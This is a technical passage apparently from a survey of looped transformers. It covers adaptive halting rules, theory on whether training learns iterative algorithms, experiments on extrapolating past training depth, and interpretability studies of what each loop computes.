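Once a model has learned to work with different loop counts, it can be trained to set its own. The variable-stopping version of the Universal Transformer uses adaptive computation time, a halting rule Alex Graves designed for recurrent networks in 2016. After each loop, the model computes a halting probability for each position and adds it to that position's running total. The position stops when the total gets close to 1. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the third would take the total past 1, so the position stops there and the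 third loop counts for only the remaining 0.2. The position's output is the average of its three states, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The stopping time is trainable because a small change in a probability changes this average smoothly. The model copies a halted position's state forward, so other positions can keep looping and still attend to it.

Halting reduced the average error on bAbI only slightly, from 0.23% to 0.21% with 10,000 training examples per task and from 5.31% to 4.55% with 1,000. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes that many later versions dropped the halting rule. One difficulty is that training must also penalize the model for each loop it uses, and results depend heavily on the size of this penalty. PonderNet, a 2021 successor, trains on the loss at each possible stopping point, weighted by the probability of stopping there, instead of averaging the states.

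### Stopping when predictions agree

Huginn can stop looping early without being trained when to stop. After each loop, it compares its next-token probabilities with those from the previous loop, and it stops once the difference, measured by KL divergence, falls below 0.0005. It took about 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, it scored 5.56 with early stopping and 5.63 without.

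Other versions of this rule compare hidden states instead of predictions, which avoids running the output layer in every loop. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) groups deep equilibrium models with these methods because they in effect stop when the hidden state converges. However, a model can settle on a wrong answer, or its answer can hold steady briefly before changing, so agreement between loops is not evidence that the answer is right.

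### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro has a small additional layer, the exit gate, that reads each token's hidden state after every loop and outputs λ(t), the probability of stopping there if the token has not stopped already. Suppose that the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 after the first three of four loops:

| Loop | λ(t) | Probability of stopping at this loop | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
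| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378 | 0.838 |
| 4 | – | 0.162 (the rest) | 1 |

The model takes its prediction from the first loop where the running total reaches a chosen threshold. Here, a threshold of 0.3 selects loop 2, and 0.5 selects loop 3.

During pretraining, Zhu and colleagues compute a loss after every loop and weight it by the probability that the gate assigns to stopping there. On its own, this would push all the probability towards the last loop, because later loops predict better, so they get more weight, train more and improve further. An entropy term counters this by lowering the total loss when the gate spreads its probabilities across loops.

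In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. If the latest loop reduced a token's loss by I, the target probability of continuing is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−50·(I − 0.005)))

A reduction of 0.05 gives w = 0.90. The improvement, I, can't be negative, so w never falls below 0.44. Even when a loop brings no improvement, the gate's target probability of stopping is only 56%.

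The trained gate does little to separate easy tokens from hard ones. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all tokens exit at loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and usually at the same loop as the token before. They attribute this to the entropy term, which applies to each token separately and so pushes every token towards the same spread of exit probabilities. Their fix is to apply the term to the average over a batch. A quarter of the tokens could then exit decisively at each of the four loops while the average stayed even across loops.

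Early exits don't save any work in Ouro's released code either. A later token that reaches loop 4 needs earlier tokens' keys and values from loop 4, so the program runs every loop for every token and then picks which prediction to use. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens use the deepest keys and values available, as Huginn does. With this change, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored 62.4% across four sets of questions using an average of 3.21 loops, compared with 60.5% for exactly three loops and 64.2% for four. A straight line between those two fixed settings would give about one point less. The advantage is larger at lower loop counts. With an average of 2.63 loops, the model scored 58.0%, where a straight line from two loops to three would give about 51%.

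### Does training find an iterative algorithm?

The theorems about computational power show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A few proofs cover training, but only for simplified models on narrow tasks.

The most studied task is in-context regression, in which the model has to infer the rule that connects pairs of inputs and outputs in its prompt. For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = w·x with w = 2. Gradient descent can find w by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it in proportion to the remaining error. With a first guess of 0 and a step size of 0.2, the next guesses are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each step has the same form, so a looped block could carry out one step per loop.

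In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang and others trained looped transformers on in-context learning tasks. They changed the loop count on a schedule and applied the loss to the last several loops, with the same target for each, which trains the block to reach the answer and stay there. Their evidence is experimental. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that training looped transformers with linear attention, which has no softmax, leads to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. This form of gradient descent adjusts the step size separately for different directions.

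Their error bound was no better than a single step of gradient descent can achieve, as *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out. That paper proves a stronger bound, in which the error can be made arbitrarily small once the loop count is proportional to log d, where d is the number of input variables. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) studies how fast the loops converge, not whether training finds them. The error after T loops is at most proportional to exp(−T/(2κ)), where κ measures how unevenly the examples cover the different directions. With κ = 10, reducing this bound tenfold takes 46 more loops.

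According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and others (2026) proved a similar result for the power method, which finds the direction that a matrix stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone turns (1, 1) into (32, 1) after five rounds, ignoring the rescaling, so the vector then points almost entirely along the first axis. A looped transformer with linear attention and normalization learns this method, and each additional loop performs another round.

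Training can fail to find an algorithm that the model has enough layers to carry out. Ye and others (2026) studied graph connectivity with a simplified transformer of L layers, which can handle graphs whose connected vertices are at most 3^L edges apart. They proved that training finds the general algorithm only if most of the training graphs are within this limit, so adding many harder graphs can prevent the model from learning the algorithm.

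Yang and colleagues' own theorem describes what happens in a looped version of this model. Under their assumptions, which include unlimited data and a symmetric starting point, the behaviour of the weights depends on one number, γ. With γ = 1, the loops carry out the exact algorithm. Training with K loops leads to

γ = (1 + δ/c)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

Here δ measures the error the exact algorithm would still have after K loops, and c is one less than the average number of separate pieces in the training graphs. For K = 3 and δ/c = 0.1, γ is 0.993. Training leads to a value slightly below 1 because this shrinks the unfinished part of the computation, where the errors are. The learned rule is therefore close to the algorithm but not identical to it.

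More training loops reduce δ and bring γ closer to 1, but they can also slow training. When γ starts below 1, the gradient contains the factor γ^((3^K − 1)/2), where K is the number of loops. If γ starts at 0.8, this factor is 0.41 with two loops, 0.055 with three and 0.00013 with four.

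## How far past its training depth can a looped transformer go?

In most experiments, a looped transformer that runs extra loops can solve problems 1.2 to 2 times as deep as the hardest ones in its training data. In two experiments from 2026, the models got much further. One model had bracket counting built in, and in the other, old information in the hidden state faded slightly with each loop.

### Mazes and bit strings

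An early test used convolutional networks, whose layers combine each position only with its neighbours, instead of transformers. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) trained networks with a looped four-layer block to find the shortest path through 9 × 9 mazes. The networks solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes with the 20 loops used in training, and over 70% with five more loops.

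Another task was running parity, which means computing, at every position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 40- and 44-bit strings. With enough extra loops, the looped networks could get more than 90% of these right. Ordinary networks with up to 528 layers never got above 53% on the 40-bit strings or 27% on the 44-bit ones, so depth alone was not enough. In one example, the looped network settled on its output bits in order from the start of the string to the end, much as a simple program would.

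The gains on chess puzzles were modest. There was also an early sign of overthinking, where a network loses a correct answer after too many loops. In one maze, the network had the right path for two loops in a row and then got a few squares wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided much of this problem by taking the answer from the loop where the network was most confident.

### Repeating one simple operation

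Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, tested looped transformers on tasks solvable by repeating one operation. They gave each training example as many loops as its solution has steps. For parity, the operation takes the next bit and flips the running answer if that bit is 1. For binary addition, it adds each column without carrying and saves the carries to add in the next round. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1 in decimal), the first round gives 10 with carries of 10, the second gives 00 with a carry of 100, and the third gives 100, which is 4.

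The training problems had fewer than 20 bits or digits. On parity, the looped model was still nearly perfect at more than 40 bits. On addition and on copying a string, it was nearly perfect on problems ten digits longer than the longest in training. An ordinary transformer with 20 times as many layers as the looped block failed on these longer addition and copying problems.

The step counts are easy to supply here because a string of 30 bits always takes 30 steps. A bracketed formula with 30 operators might be five levels deep or 30, so someone would have to know its depth in advance to supply the step count.

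On addition, copying, multiplication and listing the distinct symbols in a string, using the output from the most confident loop at test time worked almost as well as knowing how many loops were needed. Further loops didn't change the model's answer on these tasks once it had reached one, although training didn't require this. On parity and on counting the 1s in a string, the output kept changing, and choosing a loop separately for each problem worked less well. Averaging the confidence over a set of equally long problems fixed the weaker results, but this again relies on knowing that they all need the same number of loops.

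Identical training can also produce very different results. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* repeats the addition experiment many times and tests each model on 20 to 60 digits. Some runs extrapolated far, while others that had done equally well in training collapsed soon after 20 digits. The standard deviation between runs was 12.2 percentage points with matched loop counts and 8.7 points with a fixed count of 20. It was under one point for ordinary transformers, which all failed in much the same way.

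One suspected cause is that length and loop count always rise together in matched training, so the model can learn to rely on the link between them. Varying each loop count at random by up to five in either direction reduced the spread and raised typical accuracy. Varying it by up to ten still raised accuracy, but by less. Some runs also became stable without extrapolating well, so consistency between runs does not guarantee a general method.

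### Combining facts that never met in training

Kohli and colleagues trained their models with either the same number of loops for every problem or a random number for each batch, rather than matching the number of loops to the problem. This is closer to how developers train language models.

Their first experiment uses questions with only two steps and tests whether looping solves the problem of facts stored in the wrong layer. As in the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it uses 40,000 invented facts, 5% of which never appear in a two-step training question. Each test question combines two facts from that 5%.

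A four-layer transformer that ran once failed completely at such questions, however long it trained, and so did an ordinary eight-layer one. Looping the four layers twice takes the same amount of computation as running the eight-layer model, but the looped model learned to answer the questions. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which sharing weights fixed the problem. The model also learned faster with more loops. It needed about 2,000 passes through the training data with four loops, compared with 7,000 with two, and took less time to train.

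Learning went through three stages:

1. The model memorized the training questions, which took roughly 100 passes through the data.
2. Much later, it began to answer new questions about facts that it had seen in other combinations.
3. Only after it was nearly perfect on those did it begin to combine the neglected facts.

Grokking is a long delay between memorizing and generalizing. The ordinary eight-layer model also grokked, but it stopped at the second stage. The internal changes behind these stages fit the explanation that a looped model can return to the layers where it stored a fact.

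### Longer chains of lookups

For deeper chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and ten relations. The model must name the entity at the end of the chain without writing intermediate steps. Each relation it follows is one hop.

An earlier version of the data had produced a misleading result. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well even at 80 hops, some with only four loops. When the researchers swapped parts of the hidden state with those from another question, they found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations in the list, which were often enough to predict it in that data. The final version makes every relation a permutation, so the same relation never leads from two different entities to the same one. Two chains with the same relations but different starting points therefore always end at different entities, and a model has to keep track of where the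 chain began.

The models were trained on a curriculum that began with single facts and two-hop questions. Once a model answered 95% of held-out two-hop questions correctly, three-hop questions were added, and the same threshold applied at each further hop. Training ended when a model could no longer reach the threshold, so models that learned more were also trained on questions with more hops.

A model with random loop counts needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but each additional hop up to 19 took only about 8,000 steps or fewer. The model had apparently found a rule it could reuse. With a fixed count of eight loops, the models learned chains of up to 16 hops. That is two hops per loop, or two layers per hop, so a loop does not correspond to a single lookup.

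None of the models did well on chains deeper than those in training while it ran its usual number of loops. Extra loops helped, but only for models trained with more than four:

| Training data | Loops in training | Deepest chains in training | Deepest chains solved with extra loops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deep as each model could learn | 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 1.3 |
| As deep as each model could learn | 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 1.5 |
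| Same for all models | 6 | 12 hops | 14 hops | 1.2 |
| Same for all models | 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops | 1.6 |
| Same for all models | Random, 2 to 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops | 1.6 |

The last three rows are the fairer comparison, because those models trained on equally deep problems. They show that models trained with more loops can solve deeper problems. The exact limits are less certain, because training on one additional hop let the six-loop model solve problems three hops deeper at test time. This suggests that the limit varies a good deal between training runs.

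With equal training data, training with random loop counts reached no further than training with a fixed count of eight, but it used roughly half the computation because it averaged only about four loops per batch. Random loop counts also let the model progress further through the curriculum, so it extrapolated from longer chains. The model reached over 90% accuracy on chains of 20, 21 and 22 hops, whereas with fixed loop counts the curriculum got no further than 16 hops.

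None of the ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers extrapolated. They learned deeper chains than a four-layer one did, but not as deep as those learned by looped models with the same effective depth.

The result depends on how training starts. In the main experiments, the block started as the identity map. With a more usual random start, one of five runs of a five-loop model solved deeper chains and stayed stable, another stayed stable without solving deeper chains, and the other three gained from extra loops to varying degrees but later lost accuracy. Larger blocks and more training loops didn't reliably improve the ratio of test depth to training depth, even when a depth counted as solved at 60% accuracy.

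### Falling confidence and when to stop

The model's confidence in the correct answer eventually falls as it runs more loops. If it had learned an exact rule for following one relation, more loops would let it follow chains of any length. Kohli and colleagues measured confidence as the margin by which the score for the correct entity exceeds the score for its strongest competitor. At every depth they plotted, the margin rises over the first loops, peaks and then declines steadily, both for models with fixed loop counts and for models with random ones.

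The margin also peaks lower for deeper chains, so on a very long chain it may shrink to nothing before the model has finished, while on a short one the model can run many extra loops and still give the correct answer. Beyond about 15 loops, the model trained with random loop counts solved no additional chains, though its margin fell much more slowly than those of the models trained with fixed counts. Re-injecting the input, the standard remedy for overthinking, did not solve the problem here.

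A good halting rule would stop near the peak. Huginn's rule, which stops when the predictions from two successive loops nearly agree, often stopped too early. A model in the middle of a long chain may change its prediction very little from one loop to the next because it has no good candidate yet. The researchers therefore also required the prediction to have low entropy. The model stops only if

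KL divergence from the previous loop < 0.01 and entropy < 3.00

With both conditions, the number of loops followed the number of hops more closely and accuracy improved. The entropy condition is mild. If the entropy is in natural units, 3.00 corresponds to an even split between 20 answers, while an even split between all 200 entities would give 5.3. The limit on KL divergence is also 20 times looser than Huginn's, which may partly explain why agreement alone stopped these models too soon.

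### Nested expressions

In a chain, each step takes one input from the step before. A nested expression is a tree, so a model may have to finish two branches and keep both results until it can combine them. Evidence is mixed on whether looping over hidden states helps with this.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a single looped layer on Boolean expressions with up to eight levels of nesting, choosing the number of loops at random from 4 to 16. With enough loops, it still got over 90% right at depth 14, and running it for as many as 24 loops did no harm. It averaged 95% on expressions deeper than those in training, but an ordinary transformer with 6.4 times as many parameters averaged 97%. Looping therefore reduced the number of parameters needed, but it can't be the reason for the extrapolation. Chen's ordinary transformer did far better than the one in He's experiments,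 perhaps because He trained on expressions with no more than five operators.

Looping helped more on graph connectivity. Attention in this model works only along edges, so information moves one edge per loop. After training on paths of up to five edges, Chen's model solved every path of eight edges but could only guess at ten. The ordinary transformer got 77% at six edges and was guessing by eight. Making the vectors twice as wide raised the looped model's accuracy at ten edges to 84%, so the number of loops was not the only limit. No version solved paths of 12 edges.

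Adding a loss after every loop helps models that need to stop early, but it ruined extrapolation. Even at a weight of 10%, these extra losses reduced accuracy at ten edges to chance. The same model got 69% on 12-edge problems after one loop, before any information could have crossed the graph. It had probably learned to guess from clues such as the number of edges, because the loss rewarded good guesses at the first loop.

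Learned halting can also limit how far a model goes past its training depth. A version with adaptive computation time, the Universal Transformer's halting rule, ran about three loops for paths of one edge and only 4.5 loops for paths of 8 to 12 edges. Training had penalized long runs and never included a path that needed more than five loops.

The third task used shuffled sentences about family relations, mixed with irrelevant sentences. After training on chains of up to five relations, the model answered about two-thirds of the problems correctly at six and seven relations. By nine, its accuracy was close to chance, and extra loops did not help.

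Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, gave looped transformers a harder test by training them only on expressions one or two levels deep. The tasks were Boolean logic, arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, and ListOps, which nests operations such as the maximum or median of a list. Each model received the correct depth as its loop count:

| Task | Guessing | Depth 2 (in training) | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
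|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 50% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Arithmetic | 10% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| ListOps | 10% | 98% | 37% | 7% |

The scores are for models with learned position codes, and two other ways of encoding positions did no better. The scores include only runs that learned the training problems, which on arithmetic and ListOps was one run in five. Even so, using the right number of loops clearly did not help. Two depths may be too few for a model to learn to repeat a rule. Kohli and colleagues likewise found no extrapolation in models that had only reached two-hop chains.

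### What the successful tasks have in common

The models that extrapolated were small and trained from scratch on artificial problems. They had one rule to repeat and never had to choose a method, and most had a vocabulary of a few symbols or one token for each entity. A language model has to recognize that a question involves a chain, find the relevant facts in ordinary wording, and decide how many steps to take. Kohli and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to large language models.

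The gains are also modest relative to the training depth. A ratio of 1.6 takes a model from five hops to eight, or from 12 to 19. This extra depth is useful when deep training examples are scarce, but an exact algorithm would have no such limit. Yang and colleagues have proved, for a simplified looped model on graphs, that the depth and mix of the training problems determine how much harder the test problems can be.

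### Building in the bracket structure

Ito and colleagues also designed their own looped model. After training on the same expressions of depth 1 and 2, it made no mistakes on 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30. The Boolean version has 280 parameters. Nine of ten training runs succeeded on Boolean logic and ListOps, and all ten succeeded on arithmetic.

The model finds the innermost operations by counting brackets. It adds 1 at each opening bracket and subtracts 1 at each closing one. Take the expression ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)). The running count is 2 inside "(1 OR 0)" and "(NOT 0)" and 1 at the AND between them, so the two inner operations are ready. Each loop then works as follows:

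1. The model marks the stretches where the count is highest.
2. Attention gathers the symbols within each marked stretch, without mixing one stretch with another.
3. A small feed-forward network looks up the result, such as 1 for "1 OR 0".
4. The model writes the result at the operator's position, blanks the rest of the stretch and leaves everything else unchanged.

The model stops looping when no brackets are left, so it doesn't need the depth as an input. This is close to He's locate-and-replace pipeline, except that the intermediate expression stays in the hidden state, where the model rounds each vector to an exact symbol after every loop.

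The model had to learn which symbols count as opening and closing brackets, which symbols attention should gather, and the table of results. The designers built in the counting, the separation of the stretches and the rounding, and assumed that every operation has its own brackets and at most three inputs. The experiment shows that a looped model can learn an exact recursive procedure from very shallow examples if its design leaves few other possibilities. It doesn't show that an ordinary looped transformer would learn the procedure, and the designers' own comparison suggests that it would not.

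### Letting the old state fade

A much smaller change was enough in Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*. Their task was Rule 30, which updates a row of 64 bits over and over. Each new bit depends on the old bit and its two neighbours:

new bit = left XOR (old bit OR right)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Under Rule 30, 00100 becomes 01110. The rule is chaotic, so one wrong bit soon corrupts much of the row, and a model that has learned only an approximate rule quickly fails. The models trained on 1 to 12 updates, with one loop per update and a loss on the final row only.

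Plain looped transformers got at least 95% of rows entirely right up to somewhere between 18 and 31 updates, depending on the run. This is 1.5 to 2.6 times the training depth, and input re-injection did not extend it. The successful change was to multiply the old state by 0.9 before adding the block's update:

h(t+1) = 0.9·h(t) + U(h(t))

Here U is what the block would normally add to the hidden state. With this change alone, the models got 99.6% of rows right after 60 updates. Kavuncu and Hafez tried six designs in which some part of the state fades, with five runs of each. All 30 runs worked at 60 updates, and 29 still had more than half of their rows entirely right at 1,000 updates, about 83 times the training depth. A seventh design, which combined the fading with a learned gate on each update, worked at 60 updates in only two of five runs.

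Fading helps because errors from earlier loops shrink instead of accumulating. In these six designs, a small disturbance to the hidden state halved within six loops, compared with at least 32 loops without fading.

Rule 30 is an unusually favourable case, though, because every loop performs the same update, the loop count is known, and earlier rows no longer matter once the next row is complete. To evaluate a nested expression, the model must store the outer operators and the results of finished branches until they are used. When Kavuncu and Hafez trained models to recall earlier rows, making the old state fade at a fixed rate never helped. The plain looped model recalled 53.8% of rows, compared with 53.7% when it kept 90% of the old state at each loop and 44.7% when it kept 50%. Their design, LSTM-UT, adds a separate memory with a learned fading rate that depends on the input. It recalled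 67.6% of rows and also got 99.7% right after 60 updates, but they did not test it on nested expressions.

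## What does a trained loop do at each pass?

In small looped transformers trained on chains of operations, each loop usually moves the computation forward by about the same number of steps. That number depends on how many loops the model had in training. Looped language models show much less of this step-by-step pattern, although most of that evidence comes from questions that need only one or two lookups.

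Researchers mainly use two methods to study what each loop does. The first applies the model's output layer to a hidden state partway through the run, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. The second copies a hidden state from one input's run into another's and continues the run, which shows whether later loops use that state.

### Two ways to follow a chain

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) used both tools on small models that follow lookup chains among invented entities. The models loop a three-layer block and were trained on chains of up to 11 steps, with a loss on the final answer only. The matched model follows the set-up of Fan, Du and colleagues, with one loop per token of the question. The random-loop model follows that of Kohli and colleagues, with two to eight loops chosen at random. The models also differ in other ways, including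 that only the matched model re-injects the input, so the comparison can't show which difference led them to learn different methods.

Each question gives a starting entity and then the relations in order. For example, "Imagine", "performer", "spouse", "birthplace" leads to John Lennon, Yoko Ono and Tokyo. The matched model keeps the current result at a fixed position, a marker at the end of the question, and in each loop the marker's attention moves on to the next relation. The random-loop model instead places each result at the position of the relation that produced it, so the results advance along the question like a front. In simplified form:

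| After loop | Matched model, at the end marker | Random-loop model, along the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lennon | Lennon at "performer" |
| 2 | Ono | Ono at "spouse" |
| 3 | Tokyo | Tokyo at "birthplace" |

The real front in the random-loop model is less tidy. It spans two or three positions and advances by one or two per loop.

State swaps support this account. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the matched model's end marker with the state from another question, the model applied the original question's next relation to the other question's entity. If the other question had reached Paul McCartney, the next loop would look up McCartney's spouse instead of Lennon's. The swap had this effect in every case at step 5 and in 95% of cases at step 14, which is beyond the training depth.

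The matched model also has to identify which relation comes next. It has no position codes, but a relation's hidden state changes after the model has used it. Liang and colleagues gave a relation due at step 14 the state it would normally have two loops later. The model skipped it, and accuracy at that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. When they added the average difference between the states of unused and used relations, measured at steps 5 to 11, accuracy returned to 93.8%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The model therefore uses the same signal at step 14 as at the steps it was trained on, which helps explain how it can go past its training depth.

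In the random-loop model, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at position 5 with one from a question that had the same relations but a different starting entity. They kept the replacement for all remaining loops. On 14-step questions, the final answer matched the other question's answer in 73% of cases and the original question's answer in 12.5%.

### Readable but no longer usable

A hidden state can contain the right value in a form that the next step can't use. To show this, Liang and colleagues copied the random-loop model's result for step 2 to a later position, where the next relation should act on it. They used either a fresh copy, from the loop in which the result first became clearly readable, or an aged copy, from five loops later.

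The output layer still identified the correct entity in 96.9% of the aged copies. But the probability the model gave to the correct next result, averaged over 64 questions, fell from 0.650 with fresh copies to 0.038 with aged ones. Each figure is from the loop where that average was highest.

Liang and colleagues could reverse the effect by adding the average difference between fresh and aged states, which raised the score for aged copies to 0.698. Subtracting the same vector from fresh copies lowered their score to 0.031. The vector came from step 2 but also worked much later in the chain:

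| Next step | Fresh copy | Aged copy | Aged copy plus the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.038 | 0.698 |
| 9 | 0.614 | 0.015 | 0.636 |
| 12 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.666 |
| 13 | 0.336 | 0.016 | 0.555 |
| 15 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.217 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.115 |

From step 12 on, the model is past its training depth. The repair still helps, but by step 17 even a repaired copy rarely leads to the right result.

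The position that receives the result also has to be prepared by earlier loops. When Liang and colleagues reset that position to its state before the first loop, the score at step 6 dropped from 0.650 to 0.057, although the reset state still identified the relation almost perfectly.

Two more random-loop models, trained on different sets of relations, showed the same drop and recovery. The output layer recovered the entity from every aged copy in one model but from only 65.6% in the other, so some of the second model's drop may come from losing the value itself.

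### Why long chains fail

The matched model answered every 11-step question correctly, 70.3% of 19-step questions and 1.6% of 29-step ones. Liang and colleagues attribute the decline to states that deteriorate along the chain and to errors that go uncorrected.

Let h_k be the probability that step k goes wrong, given that all the steps before it were right. The probability of getting through K steps without a mistake is

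S = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_K)

Over 30 steps, an error rate of 1% per step gives S = 0.99³⁰, or 74%. A rate of 5% gives 21%. If the rate is 1% for the first 15 steps and 5% for the rest, S is 40%.

S is close to final-answer accuracy only if the model rarely recovers from a mistake, and the matched model rarely did. In a separate test on 19-step questions, 21 of 64 runs went wrong before the last step. None of them got every later step right, and only one ended with the right answer. On 29-step questions, all 64 runs went wrong and none ended with the right answer.

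The error rate must depend on the length of the whole question as well as on how late the step comes. On the 29-step questions, the model made its first mistake at around step 8 on average, well within the depth it handles perfectly in shorter questions.

Another swap shows that much of this damage comes from the end marker. Liang and colleagues compared 29-step questions with shortened versions that stopped after 19 steps. On steps 12 to 19, which the two versions share, accuracy was 5.5% in the long version and 84.0% in the short one. Replacing the long version's marker state with the short version's at the start of the relevant loop raised accuracy to 83.6%. The shared relations can't be the cause, because they attend only to earlier tokens, so their states are the same in both versions. The marker comes last and can attend to the whole question, including relations that are not yet needed.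 The signal that separates unused relations from used ones also falls to about a third of its strength between steps 11 and 23.

The random-loop model deteriorates too. On 29-step questions, its average peak confidence in the correct intermediate result fell from 0.98 at step 5 to 0.71 at step 16. Even with the loop count that turned out best for each length, it correctly answered only 41% of 19-step questions and 3% of 29-step questions.

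### Correct answers without every intermediate step

A model can reach the right answer on a long problem without representing every result along the way. Whether it has to depends partly on the task. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks repeatedly updates a number:

new number = (old number × multiplier + 1) mod M

Here "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, and each step has its own multiplier. Suppose M is 50 and the multiplier is 25. The new number is then 1 if the old one was even and 26 if it was odd. The model can get the right answer using only whether the old number was even, so it can discard everything else about the earlier steps. If M is prime and the multiplier isn't zero, different old numbers always lead to different new ones, so the model can't discard anything. Lookup chains in which every relation is a permutation don't allow this shortcut either.

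The matched model handled longer problems for all five composite values of M that Liang and colleagues tried, but for only one of the three primes, 11. The random-loop model did so for four of the composites and none of the primes. With M = 50, the matched model gave correct final answers although the output layer could barely recover the early numbers. The intermediate results were mostly readable with M = 11 and on lookup chains.

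The pattern has exceptions. The matched model extrapolated on all six sets of lookup chains, where no such shortcut exists. On another task, the random-loop model succeeded with 8 functions and failed with 16, whether or not the functions allowed information to be thrown away. Unreadable steps also don't prove that a model is using a shortcut. It might store a number in a form that the output layer can't read, or it might combine operations in pairs and so never compute most of the intermediate values.

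### How many steps fit into one loop?

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how fast the front of correct outputs advances. In their main task, the model receives a sequence of rearrangements of a few objects and has to output, at every position, the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The correct outputs spread from the start of the sequence by a roughly constant number of positions per loop.

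Models learned to go about as fast as their training required. For rearrangements of four objects, the results were:

| Loops in training for n positions | Positions per loop needed to finish | Positions per loop measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The speed also predicts how many loops a model needs at test time. Some models had only about log₂ n + 3 loops in training, which is eight for 32 positions. They learned to cover about two positions per loop, so they needed 16 loops to finish. The smallest of these models got 69% of the outputs right with eight loops and 97% with 16. Zhang and colleagues suggest a halting rule that sets the loop count to the input length divided by the measured speed.

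Combining rearrangements in pairs would have taken far fewer loops on long inputs, but none of these models learned to do it, even when the number of loops in training grew only logarithmically with input length. Training may find faster methods in other set-ups. Xu and Sato's looped models composed 64 group elements in six loops, and a method that worked through the input at a steady rate would have to cover more than ten positions per loop to do that.

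Complexity theory also did not predict which problems were hard to learn. One set of 60 rearrangements of five objects and the full set of 120 both give NC1-complete problems. Some models learned the smaller set, though only 8 of 22 training runs with n loops succeeded. None learned the full set with the usual curriculum, which lengthened the sequences in stages. When Zhang and colleagues first trained models thoroughly on combining two rearrangements, all ten runs learned the full set. The obstacle was apparently the size of the table of combinations, which has 14,400 entries for the full set and 3,600 for the smaller one.

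Most of the models the researchers examined stored each result once and could not restore it after the researchers corrupted it. One model, trained on the set of 60, repaired such damage within a loop. Looping therefore does not always prevent repair, although Liang and colleagues' matched model showed none.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, also found that the number of links a model follows per loop adapts to how many loops it has. Their prompts list the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the model has to follow up to 15 links. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to recover each intermediate node from the hidden state. All the models compared here had an effective depth of 32. On eight-link questions, a model with 16 loops usually followed about one link per loop until it had followed all eight, and then followed no more, while a model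 with four loops followed several links in each loop.

An ordinary 32-layer transformer, trained with a learning rate that let it succeed in four of five runs, solved the task differently. Almost nothing was readable until around layer 25. On a four-link question, all the intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable within about five layers. In the looped model with eight loops of four layers, they became readable one after another, a few layers apart.

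The swaps in this experiment are less conclusive than the probes. When Sesodia and colleagues inserted a state from a question about the same ring but with a different starting node, the model finished the other question's path. In a harder test, the inserted state came from a question about a different ring, so the model had to start from that question's node and follow the links in its original ring. This worked in only one of five runs.

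### Fixed points and finished work

A looped model can reach a fixed point even if it solved the problem with a front that moves through the input, rather than by gradual refinement. Once the front reaches the end of the input, nothing is left to do and the state stops changing. Zhang and colleagues point out that common tests then give misleading results. At a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing and successive loops look alike, whatever the model did earlier.

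They demonstrated this with 64 models that were all perfect on inputs of training length but ranged from 0% to 100% accuracy on longer ones. Fifty of these models solved enough examples to be tested by skipping loops, and removing a single loop never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In three other groups of 16 training runs, the best predictor of accuracy on longer inputs was always a measurement of the front, such as how much of a training-length input it covered in the available loops. The similarity between successive states predicted accuracy much less consistently.

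Fixed points are common in looped language models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* ran four models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops quickly reached fixed points, while Ouro kept drifting. Few tokens departed from their model's usual pattern. Without a system prompt, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not settle to a fixed point, for example because they cycled through a series of states.

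Input re-injection seems to matter most for whether a loop settles. In untrained 12-layer models, every design without it was unstable, and most designs with it settled. Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers was unstable with or without re-injection.

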